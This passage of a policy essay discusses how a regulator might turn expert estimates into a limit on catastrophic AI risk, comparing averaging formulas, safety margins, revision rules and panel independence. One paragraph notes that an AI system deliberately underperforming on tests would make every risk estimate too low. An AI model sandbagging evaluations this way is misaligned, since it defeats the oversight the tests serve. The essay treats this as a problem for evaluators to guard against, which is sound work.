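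NRC staff said at a public meeting that they preferred the geometric mean because it kept one extreme answer from dominating. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (2005) pointed out that earlier reactor studies had averaged the experts' probability distributions, which gave more cautious results, and that specialists had not agreed on a method. The committee was considering which breaks happen at least once in 100,000 years on average. The estimated frequency of a 7-inch break is below that threshold under the geometric mean but far above it under the arithmetic mean.

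The committee suggested choosing a break size large enough to be safe under every method, or justifying a smaller one. Applied to the AI limit, this approach would require a developer to comply under all four formulas, so the highest result, 0.69%, would determine compliance. That is cautious, but it amounts to using the mean, so one expert with a high enough estimate could block a developer.

The NRC could at least check its figures for small breaks against operating records. The geometric mean was less than 20% above the recorded frequency for one type of reactor and about twice it for the other. The arithmetic mean was two to three times too high for both. This is modest evidence for the geometric mean, because many of the specialists had started from the same records. In its final report, the NRC declined to recommend one set of estimates for all purposes.

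Research on ordinary forecasts doesn't settle the matter either. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that simple averages of yes-or-no forecasts are, on average, not extreme enough. Its remedy uses the base rate (how often such events normally happen), which nobody knows for AI catastrophes.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%, when the listener doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the event's probability is 5.5%, the mean of the two. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 3.2%. By the same reasoning, if each of the 20 AI experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is 0.69%, and a limit based on the median would allow a much higher probability of catastrophe than the one it sets.

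The geometric mean is easier to defend if extreme answers are usually mistakes. But the regulator can't tell whether the expert who said 10% is mistaken or alone has noticed a real danger. For a limit on catastrophes, the mean or a lightly trimmed mean seems the better default, because it doesn't let a majority cancel a minority's warning. The regulator should choose the number and the formula together, since a 0.1% limit on the mean is much stricter than a 0.1% limit on the median.

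### Setting a safety margin

Suppose experts often triple their estimates once they have more evidence. A developer that complies today with an estimate of 0.1% could then turn out to have carried a risk of 0.3%. To leave room for the error, the regulator can divide the limit by three:

working limit = 0.1% / 3 = 0.033%

An estimate of 0.033% can triple and still be within the real limit. In the example, this margin also removes the dispute about formulas, because all four formulas give results above 0.033%.

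British budget margins are amounts of money, but estimates of AI risk tend to be off by a multiple, so it makes more sense to divide the limit by a margin than to subtract one from it. The regulator also has to decide how often the margin may prove too small. Suppose that out of 20 past estimates, experts later left 12 unchanged and raised four threefold, three fivefold and one twentyfold. A threefold margin would have covered 16 of the 20. A fivefold margin would have covered 19, but it lowers the working limit to 0.02%.

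The EU's code of practice doesn't specify the size of its required safety margin. But under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must account for possible errors in their assessments, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For catastrophic AI risk that history is short, and later estimates may be no more accurate. In the 2025 survey on epidemics, experts' risk estimates rose fivefold when they assumed a capability that AI turned out to have already, so a threefold margin would have been too small.

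Some errors affect every expert's estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn test results into risk estimates. They warn that if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately does badly, all the estimates will be too low. They expect this problem to outweigh every other uncertainty in such models. Asking more experts wouldn't help if they all relied on the same tests, so dealing with this error requires a margin or better testing.

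A margin has drawbacks. A developer whose models carry a true risk of 0.05% would be within the real limit but over the working limit. If each extra safeguard halves the risk, a developer at 0.1% needs two more to get below 0.033%. Adding safeguards might delay a useful model, and some of the work could move to competitors outside the regulator's reach.

Margins can also compound. Suppose testers assume the worst case, experts raise their estimates to be safe, and the regulator adds its own margin. If each step adds a factor of three, the combined margin is a factor of 27, and the limit is much stricter than anyone intended. One of Chile's copper experts built this kind of caution into a forecast. Experts should give their best estimate, and the regulator should apply the whole margin openly in one place.

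### Bad news at once, good news at the next review

Chile normally keeps its trend values fixed for the whole budget year. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from repeatedly requesting new estimates until one falls below the limit. If each new estimate has an independent one-in-four chance of falling below the limit by luck, a developer that can request four has a 68% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.75⁴).

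But a fixed estimate also delays the official response to bad news. Suppose experts put a developer's yearly risk at 0.05% in January, then raise it to 0.3% at the start of March because of a new test. If the official figure stays at 0.05% until the next January, the developer officially complies all year. Yet if the old estimate was right until March and the new one is right from then on, the real risk for the year is about 0.26%. A government can repay the extra debt after a year in which its budget estimate was too favourable, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

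The regulator could therefore apply an increase in estimated risk at once but delay a decrease until the next scheduled review. Changes of formula that lower the estimate would also have to wait. For example, switching from the mean to the median would cut the figure from 0.69% to 0.055% without any new evidence.

The EU code has a partial version of this. A developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office within a reasonable time if something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. The code doesn't require a developer to wait before relying on evidence that the risk is lower.

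The main objection is that false alarms would tighten the limit. Suppose the risk stays at 0.06% all year, but each monthly estimate is equally likely to be half, equal to or double the true risk. A doubling gives 0.12%, which is over the limit. The chance of at least one false alarm in twelve months is 1 − (2/3)¹², or more than 99%. Even with four estimates a year, it is 80%.

The next review could reverse a false alarm, but reviewers may hesitate to lower the estimate. People would blame them if a disaster followed, but would hardly notice an unnecessary delay. If reviewers rarely lower estimates, false alarms become permanent and the limit keeps getting tighter. Developers would also have a reason to avoid testing between reviews, because a bad result could count against them immediately, while a good one couldn't help them until the next review.

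A second opinion would reduce the first problem. An increase could take effect immediately but lapse after a month unless another team confirmed it using its own tests. With four estimates a year and independent errors, one team has an 80% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, and the chance that the second team confirms at least one is 38%. That is still high, so the estimates would also need to be less noisy. To address the second problem, the regulator could require tests on fixed dates and have outsiders run them.

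With those additions, one-way revision seems worth its drawbacks for irreversible harms. For smaller harms, revising in both directions at once would be fairer and probably more accurate.

### Who forecasts, who models and who sets the limit

Chile's GDP experts mostly forecast quantities that statisticians will later measure. The finance ministry converts the forecasts into a trend, and the government chooses the target. A similar division of labor for AI could work as follows.

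1. **Experts forecast an observable result.** They expect 10% of novices to complete a set of laboratory tasks with the help of a new AI model.
2. **A published model converts the forecast into a risk.** It assumes that people using the AI model make two serious attempts to cause an epidemic each year. It also assumes that their success rate is one-tenth of the rate in the trial, and that 5% of successes kill more than 100,000 people. The expected number of catastrophes is 2 × 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year, a probability of about 0.1%.
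3. **A separate body compares the risk with a limit it set beforehand.** The working limit is 0.033%, so the developer must add safeguards.

Anyone can check the first step once the trial is over. If only 5% of the novices succeed, the estimated risk falls to 0.05%. The experts don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and they can't easily aim for a particular verdict. They could forecast observable quantities such as test scores or perplexity.

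The second step is harder to check. If the modellers assume that real attackers succeed one-thirtieth as often as novices in the trial, instead of one-tenth, the estimated risk falls from 0.1% to 0.033% and the developer complies with the limit, although the experts' forecasts haven't changed.

Murray and colleagues propose a method that could supply part of such a model. Experts estimate each step of an attack for about five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest test task a system can solve. Anyone with an AI system's test scores can then read off an estimate of the risk. Unlike Chile's GDP experts, these experts estimate quantities that are mostly hard to observe, so publishing the model would let people see the experts' assumptions but not check them.

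The method also combines the experts' probability distributions into one, giving each expert equal weight. The average of the combined distribution is the arithmetic mean of the experts' averages, so a regulator that adopted the method would also be adopting the arithmetic mean.

Each model covers only one scenario, so someone must decide how much of the total risk that scenario represents. If the regulator believes a scenario accounts for a quarter of the risk, it would limit that scenario's risk to 0.025%. If the true share is a tenth, a developer exactly at that limit has a total risk of 0.25%.

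Murray and colleagues tested whether an outside reviewer would notice false estimates. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve estimated probabilities, having falsified three of them along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. A test with one reviewer is weak evidence, but a regulator could easily repeat it with its own reviewers.

Several parties could still influence the result. Whoever appoints the panel can choose experts with known views. Whoever writes the questions can change the answers by redefining "catastrophe". Developers run many of the tests and know more about their AI models than anyone else, so they can affect the evidence before any expert sees it. The body that sets the limit can raise it, just as Chilean governments have loosened their fiscal targets.

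### Finding experts without ties to developers

Chile bars most state employees from its panels. The equivalent rule for AI would exclude people who work for AI developers or own shares in them, which would leave few candidates. Murray and colleagues note that few people know both AI and another field of risk well, especially biology. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code say the market for leading technical talent willing to work in government is extremely tight. They praise Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so even public bodies depend on former employees of the companies they examine.

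The work also takes much longer than forecasting the copper price. Murray and colleagues found that one risk model takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. If 20 experts worked half-time for a month on each of nine models, they would do 90 months of full-time work in total. Chile's panel members serve without pay, but an AI panel would probably need salaries, which should come from the regulator or a public fund instead of the developers.

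Using AI systems to simulate experts would be cheaper, and Murray and colleagues do this with five invented expert profiles. But one AI system simulating five experts may make the same mistake in all five estimates. If a developer's own system supplied the estimates, the conflict of interest would return in another form.

Some independent expertise exists. Murray and colleagues' earlier workshop on cyberattacks included people from Inria (a French public research institute), Cisco and the AI Security Institute. For biological risks and loss of control, a complete ban on ties might exclude too many people who understand the evidence.

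The NRC accepted such ties on its panel, which included employees of Westinghouse, which builds reactors, and Exelon, which runs them, alongside consultants, laboratory researchers and a Swedish regulator. The NRC named the panel members and published each one's answers. An AI regulator could also publish the mean with and without the experts who have ties. If the mean were 0.15% without them and 0.08% with them, the public would know that compliance depended on their estimates.
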